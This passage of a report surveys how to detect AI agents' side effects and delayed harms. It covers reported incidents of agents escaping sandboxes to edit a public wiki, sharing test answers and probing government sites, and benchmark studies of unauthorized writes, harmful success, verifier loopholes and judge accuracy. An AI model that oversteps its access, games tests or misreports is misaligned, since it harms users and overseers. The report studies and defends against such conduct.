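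The evidence was already in the transcripts, but Irregular says it was hard to find because such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because a log of simulated attacks is full of actions that look suspicious but are part of the test. A traffic log might have been easier to use. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, so any connection to an outside address would have been an unexpected effect, whatever the agent was trying to do. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

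Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had also reached a real website. Semafor reports that Meta's models had compromised an outside organization during Irregular's tests. These developers, too, depended on a contractor's records for much of the evidence.

### Effects that outsiders found on public pages

The agents that edited DseWiki, a public German programming wiki, left traces that anyone could see. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The agents made their first successful edit on May 24, as tbreak (2026) reports, and used the site to exchange test answers and other messages. They made more than 15,000 edits in about two months.

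The wiki's moderator noticed unwanted posts on June 2, according to Business Today (2026), and began deleting pages that month, believing they were spam. The Nightingale collective, a group of outside researchers, spotted the activity in August and connected it to OpenAI. Reuters made the case public on September 4. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it only after that.

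The researchers' case for attributing the edits to OpenAI combined several clues:

- About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Anyone can choose such a name, so this is weak evidence by itself.
- About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI often uses. So do many other companies.
- The edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. This suggests that someone at the company had noticed and intervened, but the timing could in principle be a coincidence.

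Together these clues were fairly strong, and OpenAI's confirmation settled the main question. The company still disputed that the activity was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* entry. The number of agents is less certain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 names, but an agent could use several names or share one with other agents.

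Other volunteers then used the wiki posts to look for similar activity elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how one of them had his own AI agent search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. His group found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of these finds consisted of only a few posts, and much of the activity has not been independently confirmed. Most of the sites have not been linked to any company. This method is also more likely to find agents that reuse phrases, so it can't establish how many sites were affected.

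Some traces of agents appeared in records that weren't meant to track them. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University listed tens of thousands of requests for a single news page, along with agents' queries about FBI crime data. The crime figures were meant for the public. The page was good evidence that someone had sent the queries, but the link to OpenAI was again an inference.

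OpenAI disclosed incidents involving federal websites on September 25. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their task while gathering and distributing information from such sites. In this case, OpenAI's account is better evidence of who ran the agents than any public trace, but outsiders can't check whether it is complete. The AI evaluator Transluce separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but the department's server logs or OpenAI's records could probably confirm it or rule it out.

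## Finding consequences that appear later

Anthropic learned in July about an incident from April, although the evidence had been in its transcripts the whole time. A delayed effect is one that arises or becomes visible only after the task has ended. An audit run right after the agent's last call will usually miss it, and how to find it depends on why it was delayed.

### Four kinds of delay

Some actions have effects that appear only later. An agent may schedule a job for the end of the month or change a setting that matters only when someone next uses it. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a computer to calculate lighting for a video game. To train a model in a later task, the agent plans to install a newer graphics driver, which would disable a component that the lighting software needs. The training might go well, and nobody would notice the failure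 until someone next calculated the lighting.

Other effects happen immediately but go unnoticed. In an example from *RevGuard* (2026), an agent opens the file of a jointly written paper to change the title. Before the agent saves, a co-author edits a section. The agent then saves its older copy over the file, which erases the co-author's edit. The paper has its new title and still compiles, so the task looks finished. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from Intel's librealsense project. GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined the constant, which caused an error when the script ran. It took a maintainer more than three weeks to fix this.

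Errors can also accumulate. Suppose an agent splits an accounting ledger into categories on Monday and converts the amounts to euros on Tuesday. If it misplaces two entries on Monday, it starts Tuesday's conversion from a damaged ledger and may add more errors. After twenty edits, the ledger can be unreliable even if each edit looked acceptable.

Finally, some consequences appear later because people or programs act on what an agent did. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) simulate a produce wholesaler that uses an agent to order its stock. If the agent orders too little and a restaurant gets an incomplete delivery, the restaurant places smaller orders in the following weeks. Errors can also spread between programs. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tests delegation with document summaries that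 contain one planted false claim. An agent that relies on such a summary can repeat the error in its own work.

An auditor has to wait for only some of these consequences to appear. Comparing two versions of the paper would reveal the lost revision within a minute. The restaurant has not yet placed its smaller order, so no comparison can reveal it.

### Why benchmarks rarely record delayed effects

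Most benchmark episodes end when the agent stops. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, an episode ends when the agent calls "finish" or runs out of time, according to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026). A verifier then scores the result. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) also scores the state at the end of an episode, which may last five minutes.

A check run at the end of a task will miss the effects of a job scheduled for the next morning. It can also miss damage that has already happened. If an agent changes a document's title but erases a co-author's revision, a verifier that checks only for the new title will pass it. Errors can't accumulate across tasks if every task starts from a fresh copy of the environment, and the environment usually has no customers or colleagues to react to what the agent did.

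Short tests can also be a poor guide to longer work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much of a document's content survived repeated editing. After two edits, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal, at 91.5% and 91.1%. After twenty, GPT 5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

### Letting the environment run on

The simulated wholesaler, called SMB Bench, runs for 90 days. Each morning, the agent reads the business's records, orders produce, and decides whether to cover shortfalls with expensive local purchases. Fixed rules then simulate the suppliers and customers. After three weeks of receiving 10% less than they ordered, restaurants cut their orders by about two-thirds.

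An agent could raise its profit by neglecting customers in the final weeks of the 90-day simulation. The score therefore includes a deduction for orders that dissatisfied customers will no longer place in the 28 days after the simulation ends.

The design also helps establish what caused a change. Each business runs in a normal version and in versions where customers react to shortfalls, and all versions look identical to the agent on the first day. Between day 14 and day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 increased the share of orders it protected against shortfalls by 25.6 percentage points in the normal version and by 13.2 points in the version that added only customer reactions. Because the increase was larger in the normal version, the 13.2-point increase is not good evidence that the agent was responding to lost customers.

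The simulator can also restart from any morning with a different decision. Two models had often written that they needed more stock but then did not order it. When Bansal and colleagues replayed those cases with the orders placed, the business gained 1.3% to 2.7% of its quarterly sales. An auditor of a real business could only estimate such a gain, as with the inaction baseline.

The agents usually failed to notice the delayed effects of their own actions. In 323 runs with customers who react, nine models connected falling orders to their own incomplete deliveries in 69 runs (21%). In 12 runs (4%), they also protected all customers within three days. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and did not turn on the protection until day 71. An auditor should therefore not rely on an agent's explanation of why business is declining.

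A simulator can show only the reactions its designers built into it. SMB Bench also keeps the agent working throughout the simulation, so it doesn't isolate what happens after an agent stops. A tester could isolate those effects by replacing the agent with a fixed buying rule on day 30.

### Checking documents at intervals

Accumulated damage to a document is hard to measure because each edit often has no correct version to compare the result with. Laban and colleagues solved this by pairing every edit with its inverse. For example, a model splits a ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back in date order in a separate session. If it makes no mistakes, the merged ledger is equivalent to the original.

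The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers documents from 52 professional fields. For each field, a program extracts the content and computes a similarity score. Reordering a recipe's ingredients does not lower the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 does. Ten round trips make 20 edits, and the program scores the document after each round trip.

All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 edits, the average loss was 50%, and even the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) lost an average of 25%. In a longer test, GPT 5.4 was down to 58.7% after 100 edits and still declining. The main exception was Python code, which most models handled almost without loss.

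The damage was less gradual than it appears from the averages. Many round trips were nearly perfect, but a few lost 10 points or more, and these caused about 80% of the total loss. With GPT 5.4, 13.9% of runs had such a failure in the first round trip, and 55.2% had at least one by the tenth. Checking only the first round trip would have caught about a quarter of the affected runs.

Weaker models mostly damaged content by deleting it, while the best models mostly introduced errors into it. Counting a ledger's entries would reveal a deletion but not an altered amount, so a periodic check should also compare the amounts with the original.

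These results are a warning rather than an estimate of what happens in offices. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that production systems can add verification steps. The researchers gave some models tools for editing files and running code, which lowered their scores, but these tools were basic. The newest GPT model tested was from March 2026. Scores for OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months before that, so current models probably do less damage.

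### Tracing later fixes back to an agent's code

Public code repositories are the best long-run evidence of agents' real work because version control records every later change. Agents usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that becomes part of the project when someone merges it. Researchers can then look for later fixes and trace them back to the agent's code.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests from five coding agents for 30 days each. In 22.9% of cases, they found a later pull request that fixed something and edited at least one of the same files. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether the later pull request repaired the earlier change, and only 4.5% remained. A shared file is therefore weak evidence that one change made another necessary.

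In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) traced individual lines in 182 repositories. They followed each added line until a later change altered or deleted it. They then classified the purpose of that change, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, mainly from the change's description and the files involved.

Both methods miss faults that nobody has fixed. To find these, Liu and colleagues ran automatic code checkers before and after each of about 302,600 AI-written changes, and again on the latest version of each project. The changes had introduced 484,366 issues, and 22.7% of those the researchers could track were still in the latest version. Of all the issues introduced, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. The study followed only AI-written code, so it can't show whether people leave fewer issues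 behind.

### Comparing agents' code with people's code

The other studies did compare agents with people, and did so within the same repositories because projects differ greatly in how often their code changes. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) made this comparison using 648,959 lines of code, followed for at least five months.

| Study | What it followed | Agents compared with people (95% interval) |
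|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 2,012 agent and 4,063 human pull requests, for 30 days | 1.62 times the odds of a verified fix (1.10–2.39) |
| Xia and Miller | All lines added in 182 repositories over 13 months | 1.11 times the rate of any change (0.85–1.45); 1.49 times the rate of corrections (1.05–2.12) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 repositories | 0.83 times the rate of any change (0.75–0.93) |

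The rates in the last two rows are hazard ratios. A hazard ratio compares how likely agent and human lines are to change at any given moment, among lines that have not changed yet. Researchers can therefore include lines that were still unchanged when the study ended. A simple count of surviving lines can mislead because newer code has had less time to change. In Xia and Miller's data, 75.8% of agent lines survived, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but the agent lines were younger on average.

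The results conflict less than they seem to, because developers also change good code to add features. Most plausibly, people rewrite agents' code about as often as human code but have to correct it somewhat more. By 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

This reading is still uncertain. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analyzed their data in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a line and what counts as a change. For agents that a developer supervises, such as Copilot, the code lasted at least as long as human code in almost every analysis. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across repositories, its code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when the researchers treated every line as independent, but in only 3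 when they allowed for lines in the same project often changing together. The higher rate of corrections that Xia and Miller found also depended on how the purpose of a change was classified.

Even the choice between counting lines and counting pull requests can reverse a result. Rahman and colleagues give the example of 100 pull requests, where one adds 10,000 lines and the others add 10 lines each. If someone reformats the large one a week later, 91% of the lines have changed but only 1% of the pull requests have.

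The comparisons between agent and human code are also uncertain because people may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves, and some "human" code was probably written with unrecorded AI help. Two of the three comparisons cover only pull requests from before August 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

### How long to watch

An invented example shows how much a short watch can miss. Suppose half of all eventual faults surface within 30 days, and that every fault still hidden has the same chance of surfacing on any given day. The share that surfaces within t days is then

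$$F(t)=1-2^{-t/30}.$$

| Length of watch | Share of eventual faults seen |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 15% |
| 30 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 88% |
| 130 days | 95% |

An auditor who finds three faults in the first week should therefore expect about 20 in total. Finding none in a week would be weak evidence that the work is sound.

Real faults may not follow this curve. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, compared with only 30% on the invented curve. But their study ended at 30 days, so it didn't count later fixes. A short observation period can also hide a difference between groups. Rahman and colleagues found practically the same rate of change for agent and human lines in the first 14 days (a hazard ratio of 1.01), and a gap appeared only after that.

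Some faults may take longer to surface than any of these studies lasted. Xia and Miller ran a security scanner on each change and found serious weaknesses 1.51 times as often per line in agents' code. But security fixes to that code were not significantly more frequent. Either many of the weaknesses remain undiscovered, or the scanner raised false alarms.

An auditor can often avoid long monitoring by working out why an effect would be delayed. A scheduled job has a date, so the auditor can check just after it runs. After a driver update, someone can test the lighting software that uses the driver on the same day. Customers and colleagues have no fixed date for reacting, so the auditor has to check repeatedly over weeks or months. Those checks work only if the records linking the change to the agent are kept that long.

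### Predicting harm instead of waiting

Waiting for consequences means that harm can be observed only after it happens. Xiong and colleagues instead trained a model, VANGUARD, to predict what an agent's run will lead to. At each step, VANGUARD reads the user's request and the run so far and writes a short summary of the predicted outcome. It then uses this summary to judge whether the run is safe, and blocks the action if it is not.

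Their training method, JANUS, rewards each predicted summary S with

$$r=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Sim}(S,s)+\lambda u.$$

Here s summarizes what actually happened next in the training example, and Sim measures how well the prediction matches it. The term u measures how much the prediction helped the model reach the right safety verdict, and λ sets the balance between Sim and u, which the main version weights equally.

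Without a guard, an average of 39.7% of test cases across four safety benchmarks ended in a successful attack or another unsafe outcome. Six other defenses reduced this to 23.0% on average, and VANGUARD reduced it to 7.1%. In the benchmark that also measured ordinary work, agents completed 68% of their tasks with or without VANGUARD.

The predictions themselves contributed to this. On three of the benchmarks, the rate of unsafe outcomes was 7.2% when VANGUARD wrote predictions and 12.3% when it judged without them. Giving it a summary of what actually happened later lowered the rate to 5.2%. Early predictions were much less useful. When VANGUARD could see only the first quarter of each run, the rate was 28.0%.

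These are good results for a guard, but a forecast of harm is weaker evidence than an observed effect. VANGUARD was trained on simulated runs in which a language model generated the tools' responses, and GPT-5.5 supplied the safety labels. Its forecasts therefore reflect other models' predictions and may miss the effects of a hidden database trigger or an unusual customer. Its training data also covered only the remaining steps of each run, not the weeks after it.

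Blocking an action also prevents anyone from learning whether the forecast was right. If VANGUARD stops the driver update, the lighting software keeps working, whether or not the update would have broken it. False alarms can block legitimate work. A version of VANGUARD with λ set to 0.75 let through the fewest unsafe outcomes (3.4%), but agents completed only 46% of their ordinary tasks.

An auditor can still use a forecast to decide what to test. Someone could install the new driver on a spare computer and run the lighting software there. If the software fails, the auditor has observed the effect before it disrupts anyone's work.

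## Measuring side effects in benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a program that scores each attempt. Its builders write the requests and create the inboxes, calendars and databases, so they can decide before any run which changes to accept. They can also give every agent the same opportunities to go wrong. An auditor of a working agent can rarely do either.

### From a side effect to a score

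Suppose a benchmark includes the organizer's request to move her review, and the client must not get an email. An agent attempts the task 200 times:

- In 160 runs, it moves the review and changes nothing else.
- In 20 runs, it moves the review and emails the client.
- In 5 runs, it emails the client but doesn't move the review.
- In 15 runs, it changes nothing.

The agent moved the review in 180 of 200 runs, a task success rate of 90%. It caused side effects in 25 of all 200 runs (12.5%) and in 20 of the 180 successful runs (11.1%). The second rate matters most to people who check only whether the agent did its job, because it is the share of apparent successes with a side effect they would miss.

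Both figures depend on how well the scoring program classifies each run. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) distinguishes a task's postcondition (the changes it requires) from its frame condition (everything that must stay the same). A program that checks only the postcondition would give all 180 successful runs the same score.

### Three kinds of scoring test

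One option is final-state evaluation, which *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) defines as counting a task as solved if the run ends in a state equivalent to a predefined target. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used this test for customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a database of orders or flights, and the program then compares the whole database with the one the correct actions would have produced. The agent can reach the target through any sequence of actions, but the run fails if an extra write is still in the database at the end.

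Checking the final database against an expected one works only if each task has a single correct outcome. τ-bench describes running each retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguous instructions, and rewriting them until none were found. The paper also acknowledges that a passing run may still be wrong. For example, an agent might process a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires, and the final database would be the same as if it had asked.

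A second option is to compare every write, including those the agent later reversed, with a set of permitted writes. EffectWorld's checker uses a similar method. The main difficulty is defining the permitted set, because people disagree about what a request allows.

The third option is to ask a language model to judge the run, since it can recognize harm that nobody listed in advance. An early benchmark, ToolEmu, used one language model to simulate the tools and another to look for risky behavior. According to Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, this took about 15 minutes, while a real test environment would have taken about 8 hours. ToolEmu had 144 test cases, and human reviewers confirmed that only 68.8% of the failures it identified were real risks.

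Li and colleagues surveyed 40 safety benchmarks for agents and found that 28 used fixed rules, 7 used a model as judge, 4 combined the two, and 1 used criteria that people wrote for each task.

Combining methods makes sense when some effects leave better evidence than others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the files before and after a coding task to find any the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked. This comparison can't show which files the agent read, so the paper uses a language model to judge that from the logs.

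### How an extra change gets past the tests

Many tasks have several acceptable outcomes, so benchmark builders often test selected properties of the final state instead of the whole database. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark that simulates everyday apps, for example, checks which tables changed as well as the requested result, making it an early attempt to detect unexpected changes.

Abrich examined these tests by taking correct runs, adding one mistake to each, and scoring them again. In one task, the agent has to request payment from coworkers who owe money for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker got two requests, and the run still passed. The tests use the recipient to match each new request to an expected payment, so the duplicate matches too, and no test counts the requests.

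Repeating the last write added a duplicate record in 5 of the 16 task templates audited. The tests rejected the duplicate in three of these templates and accepted it in the other two, which covered six tasks. An extra test for each of these two templates counted the new records, and it rejected all six faulty runs and accepted all six correct ones.

WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in business software, detects side effects with a script in the web page that sets a flag when an agent changes a field outside the task. Submitting the form usually erases the flag because it loads a new page. When the scoring program ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Running it after each field caught 16 of 24 such runs but missed the 8 in which the extra field came last and was a text or reference field.

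Both benchmarks were much better at checking the requested work. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with missing work or a wrong value. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93, and the other 9 were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value.

Abrich designed the mistakes after reading the scoring code, so these counts don't show how often the tests miss side effects in ordinary runs. Agents do make this kind of mistake, though. Among AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of those issued the same call twice. All 29 failed at least one test, so none got undeserved credit. Missed side effects may matter more in training, where developers use benchmark scores as rewards. If a duplicate passes, the agent gets the same reward as for a correct run, so training doesn't discourage it.

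### SABench: comparing writes with an authorization

SABench, the benchmark that *Task Success Is Not Enough* introduces, makes side effects the main measurement. It contains 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each has a starting state, a request, conditions for success and a set of authorized writes. The unauthorized writes in a run, which the paper calls collateral damage (CD), are

$$\mathrm{CD}(\tau)=\mathrm{set}(W(\tau))\setminus\big(A_{\text{explicit}}\cup A_{\text{implicit}}\big).$$

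Here τ is the tool trace and W(τ) is the sequence of successful writes in it. A_explicit contains the writes that the user authorized, and A_implicit contains the only bookkeeping exception, which is marking a message as read. The backslash removes both sets from W(τ), and the remaining writes are collateral damage.

For example, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a technical fault, and the ticket system contains a linked ticket about the same fault. The only authorized write is a reply to the client. If the agent replies and also comments on the linked ticket, it satisfies the goal, but the comment remains in CD(τ). Four of the 11 models in the study did this.

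SABench varies two things. The first is the state structure, meaning how the item that the agent should change is connected to other items.

| State structure | Situation | Tasks | Runs with an unauthorized write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The item is largely isolated | 62 | 9.4% |
| Dependent | The item belongs to a recurring series, an email thread or a group of tickets | 40 | 22.1% |
| Externally reachable | A change could reach people outside the company | 48 | 11.0% |
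| Cross-tool | Related items exist in other tools | 51 | 21.0% |

The second is the trap family, the kind of mistake that the task invites.

| Trap family | Example request | Unauthorized write | Tasks | Runs with an unauthorized write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when there are two | Forwarding either one without asking | 45 | 38.8% |
| Mis-targeting | Reply to the latest request, when a similar message exists | Replying to the wrong message | 51 | 7.8% |
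| Cascade harm | Move a review that outside partners attend | Sending them invitations that nobody asked for | 53 | 6.5% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also commenting on the internal ticket | 52 | 11.0% |

Every trap family appears with every state structure. The 201 tasks come from 47 templates, so many of them are variations on the same situation.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and five from other developers: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. Each model attempted each task once, making 2,211 runs. Developers have released newer models since, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

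### Where the 12.8% comes from

The agents satisfied the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized write in 15.2%. They did both in 11.4%. The share of goal-satisfied runs with an unauthorized write is therefore

$$\frac{11.4\%}{89.2\%}\approx 12.8\%.$$

This figure is easy to misread because of how SABench scores ambiguous tasks. The right first step in these tasks is to ask a question, so they have no conditions for success. A run automatically satisfies an empty list of conditions, and all 495 runs on ambiguous tasks therefore count as goal-satisfied, whatever the agent did. Separating them changes the result considerably:

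| | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,211 | 495 | 1,716 |
| Goal satisfied | 1,972 | 495 | 1,477 |
| Goal satisfied, with an unauthorized write | 252 | 192 | 60 |
| Share of goal-satisfied runs | 12.8% | 38.8% | 4.1% |

The 4.1% figure (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%) is the better estimate of how often a completed task concealed an unauthorized write. The 38.8% figure is also informative, but it measures how often agents guessed when their instructions had told them to ask.

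The published counts also show that failed runs were much more likely than successful ones to contain an unauthorized write. On the non-ambiguous tasks, 85 of the 239 failed runs (36%) contained one. A single mistake can cause both the failure and the unauthorized write, as when an agent replies to the wrong email. An auditor who looks for side effects only in successful runs would miss these cases.

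Task success did not reliably indicate which models stayed within their authorization. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 satisfied the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorized writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorized writes, at 5.5%, but it also asked unnecessary questions most often, doing so instead of acting in 17.3% of runs where the request was clear.

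### Why an unauthorized write is not the same as harm

SABench measures whether an agent exceeded its authorization, not how serious the consequences would be. An internal comment on a ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong customer. SABench does label writes that people outside the company could see, which occurred in 169 of the 337 runs with an unauthorized write, though even those may be harmless.

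Some actions that SABench counts as violations would please the user. One is moving a review and sending new invitations to the outside partners without instructions, which many organizers would welcome. In an ambiguous task, forwarding one of Alice's emails is also a violation, even if the agent happens to choose the right one.

Authorized writes can also cause harm. The authorization check compares the action, the item and the fields the agent changed, so a reply to the right client would pass even if it promised a refund nobody had approved. The formula also treats the writes as a set, which drops duplicates, so sending the same authorized reply twice would not count as collateral damage. AppWorld's payment task has a similar gap. EffectMatch avoids this problem by comparing multisets, which keep duplicates.

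What an authorization covers is partly a matter of opinion. Three people reviewed 106 writes for *Task Success Is Not Enough* without seeing SABench's verdicts. A majority gave a clear answer on 78 of them and agreed with SABench on 72 of those. The other 28 had no clear majority.

The share of runs with an unauthorized write falls from 15.2% to 13.3% if the definition allows any extra action on an item the user had authorized the agent to change, and to 7.6% if it counts only externally visible writes. The ranking of the models stays similar under both definitions, so SABench is more reliable for comparing models than for estimating an absolute rate.

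SABench can also miss side effects. It extracts writes from the tool trace, so it would not detect a change made by a hidden database trigger.

### VeriHarm-Bench: writing the task and the harm test together

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for specific harm rather than breaches of authorization. In the paper, "harmful success" means that an agent completes an innocent request but also does damage the user did not ask for.

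The paper's example starts with a request for a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. A slightly altered request adds that running the script again should not append the same content twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the file it copied from, so the merged file is correct but the user has lost the original.

A builder could not write a harm test for this task without first knowing how an agent might go wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore had language models develop the request and the harm test together:

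1. An agent attempts an ordinary command-line task that already has a test of correctness.
2. A second model reads the record of that run. It alters the request slightly, either by leaving something unclear or by giving the agent more freedom, and writes a test for one harmful outcome. The request must not ask for that outcome.
3. The agent attempts the altered task without seeing the correctness test that will score it or the harm test.
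4. Both tests inspect the final state. If the agent completed the task and caused the harm, the task becomes a candidate. Otherwise, the second model revises the request and the harm test, with up to five proposals in total.

The correctness test stays the same throughout, which helps keep the altered request from becoming a different task. This search started from 200 tasks, with four agents and two models writing the alterations, and produced 1,046 candidates. The two models then scored every candidate on criteria such as whether the harm test was correct and whether the harm was unintended. The 150 highest-scoring candidates became VeriHarm-Bench.

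People checked 25 of these 150 tasks and judged 84% valid, compared with 8% of a sample from the lowest-scoring candidates. The scores were therefore useful for choosing tasks, but perhaps one in six tasks in the final benchmark is flawed. Some of what the benchmark counts as harm may be something the user could reasonably have wanted.

Chen and colleagues then tested four newer agents that had played no part in building the benchmark. Even stronger models have come out since.

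| Model | Task accuracy | Completed with the harm | Completed without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

The last column is the safe success rate. On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks but only 37.0% without causing the harm. A benchmark that scored only the requested result would therefore have made them look far safer than they were.

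Each harm test checks the final state for one harmful outcome. If an agent empties the file it checks but also deletes an unrelated one, the test may count only the emptied file. Like a snapshot comparison, the test also misses changes that the agent later reversed.

### Why these tasks cannot give an everyday rate

A task could enter VeriHarm-Bench only if an agent had already caused harm while completing it, so the 58% figure is not an estimate of how often agents do damage in ordinary tasks.

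Suppose a company gives its agent 10,000 tasks, and 100 of them contain a trap like the one with the merged files. The agent causes harm in 58 of those 100 and in none of the others, so its everyday rate of harm is 0.58%. A benchmark builder who kept only the 100 tasks with traps would measure 58%. To estimate its everyday rate from the benchmark figure, the company would need to know how common such tasks are in its own work, which VeriHarm-Bench doesn't measure.

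Testing new agents only partly solves this problem. It usefully shows that the harm was not peculiar to the agents used in the search, but the new agents still faced tasks chosen for being dangerous. The search could also make up to five proposals. The first led to harmful success in 16% or 21% of attempts, depending on which model wrote the alterations, and the rate rose to 64% or 71% when later proposals were included.

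A builder can instead choose tasks without waiting for a real agent to fail. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run a cautious, a moderate and an overeager scripted agent on each task. They keep the task only if the cautious agent triggers fewer traps than the overeager one and the job can be finished without triggering any. This makes the score more likely to reflect the agent's caution, but every task still contains a trap, so the results don't show how often an agent would overstep in everyday work either. To estimate that rate, a builder would have to draw tasks at random from real work.

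### Observed effects and model judges

A model judge seems to avoid much of this work, because nobody has to write a permitted set or a harm test for each task. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares observed effects with judges' labels.

One study used simulated shop tasks based on τ-bench. In each of 100 cases, an agent proposed an action, such as canceling an order. The researchers ran each case once with the action approved and once with it rejected, then checked the shop's records. Across GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, no rejected action took effect in 300 runs, and 7 of 300 approved actions remained unfinished. Newer models have come out since the study.

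Deng and colleagues also had AI annotators label the severity of problems and the meaning of workflows. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.35 to 0.37 for severity and 0.19 to 0.48 for workflow meaning, so the researchers relied on the observed effects for their main results.

These kappas measure how well the annotators agreed with each other, not with the shop's records. They don't prove that a model would misjudge whether an order was canceled, which is easier to judge than how severe a mistake was. Kappa can also be low when a label is rare. If two judges each flag 2 of 100 runs and only one of those runs is the same, they agree on 98 runs, but kappa is 0.49. But if two judges often disagree about severity, a benchmark's severity score will depend on which judge the builder picked.

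In another test, the same researchers ran 59 public workflows that ask a person to approve or reject an action. Four carried out the action after a rejection. One of these followed its rejection branch correctly and then wrote "Approved" into the record. All four contained an approval step, so a reviewer who only checked for that step, without observing what the workflow did, would have passed them.

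Judges also have trouble noticing side effects in long runs. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing computer tasks, then paired some recordings with a slightly different instruction so that a competent-looking run no longer matched the request. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a 195-step recording in which the person had published content that the instruction did not mention. The best judge, GPT-5.5, had a balanced accuracy of 80.9% on the difficult tasks, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. It rejected 90% of the mismatched runs on those tasks, but according to Abrich, it correctly identified only 24.1% of the benchmark's 232 bad side effects. Such a judge can be useful for rejecting runs even if it is a poor source of side-effect counts.

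How many harms a benchmark detects depends partly on the evidence its judge receives. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared two judges. One received the tool trace and the agent's final message. The other received no trace but could inspect the files, pages and other state that the agent left behind. Of 127 confirmed harms, both judges detected 66, only the state judge detected 33, only the trace judge 10, and neither 18. Flagging a run when either judge objected caught 86% of the harms, compared with 60% for the trace judge alone.

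The improvement came with more false alarms. On 86 harmless runs, the trace judge raised 6 and the state judge raised 14, so the combination must raise between 14 and 20. A single judge given both kinds of evidence did not work as well. Compared with the judge that had only the state, it made about half as many calls to inspect the state and missed more harm.

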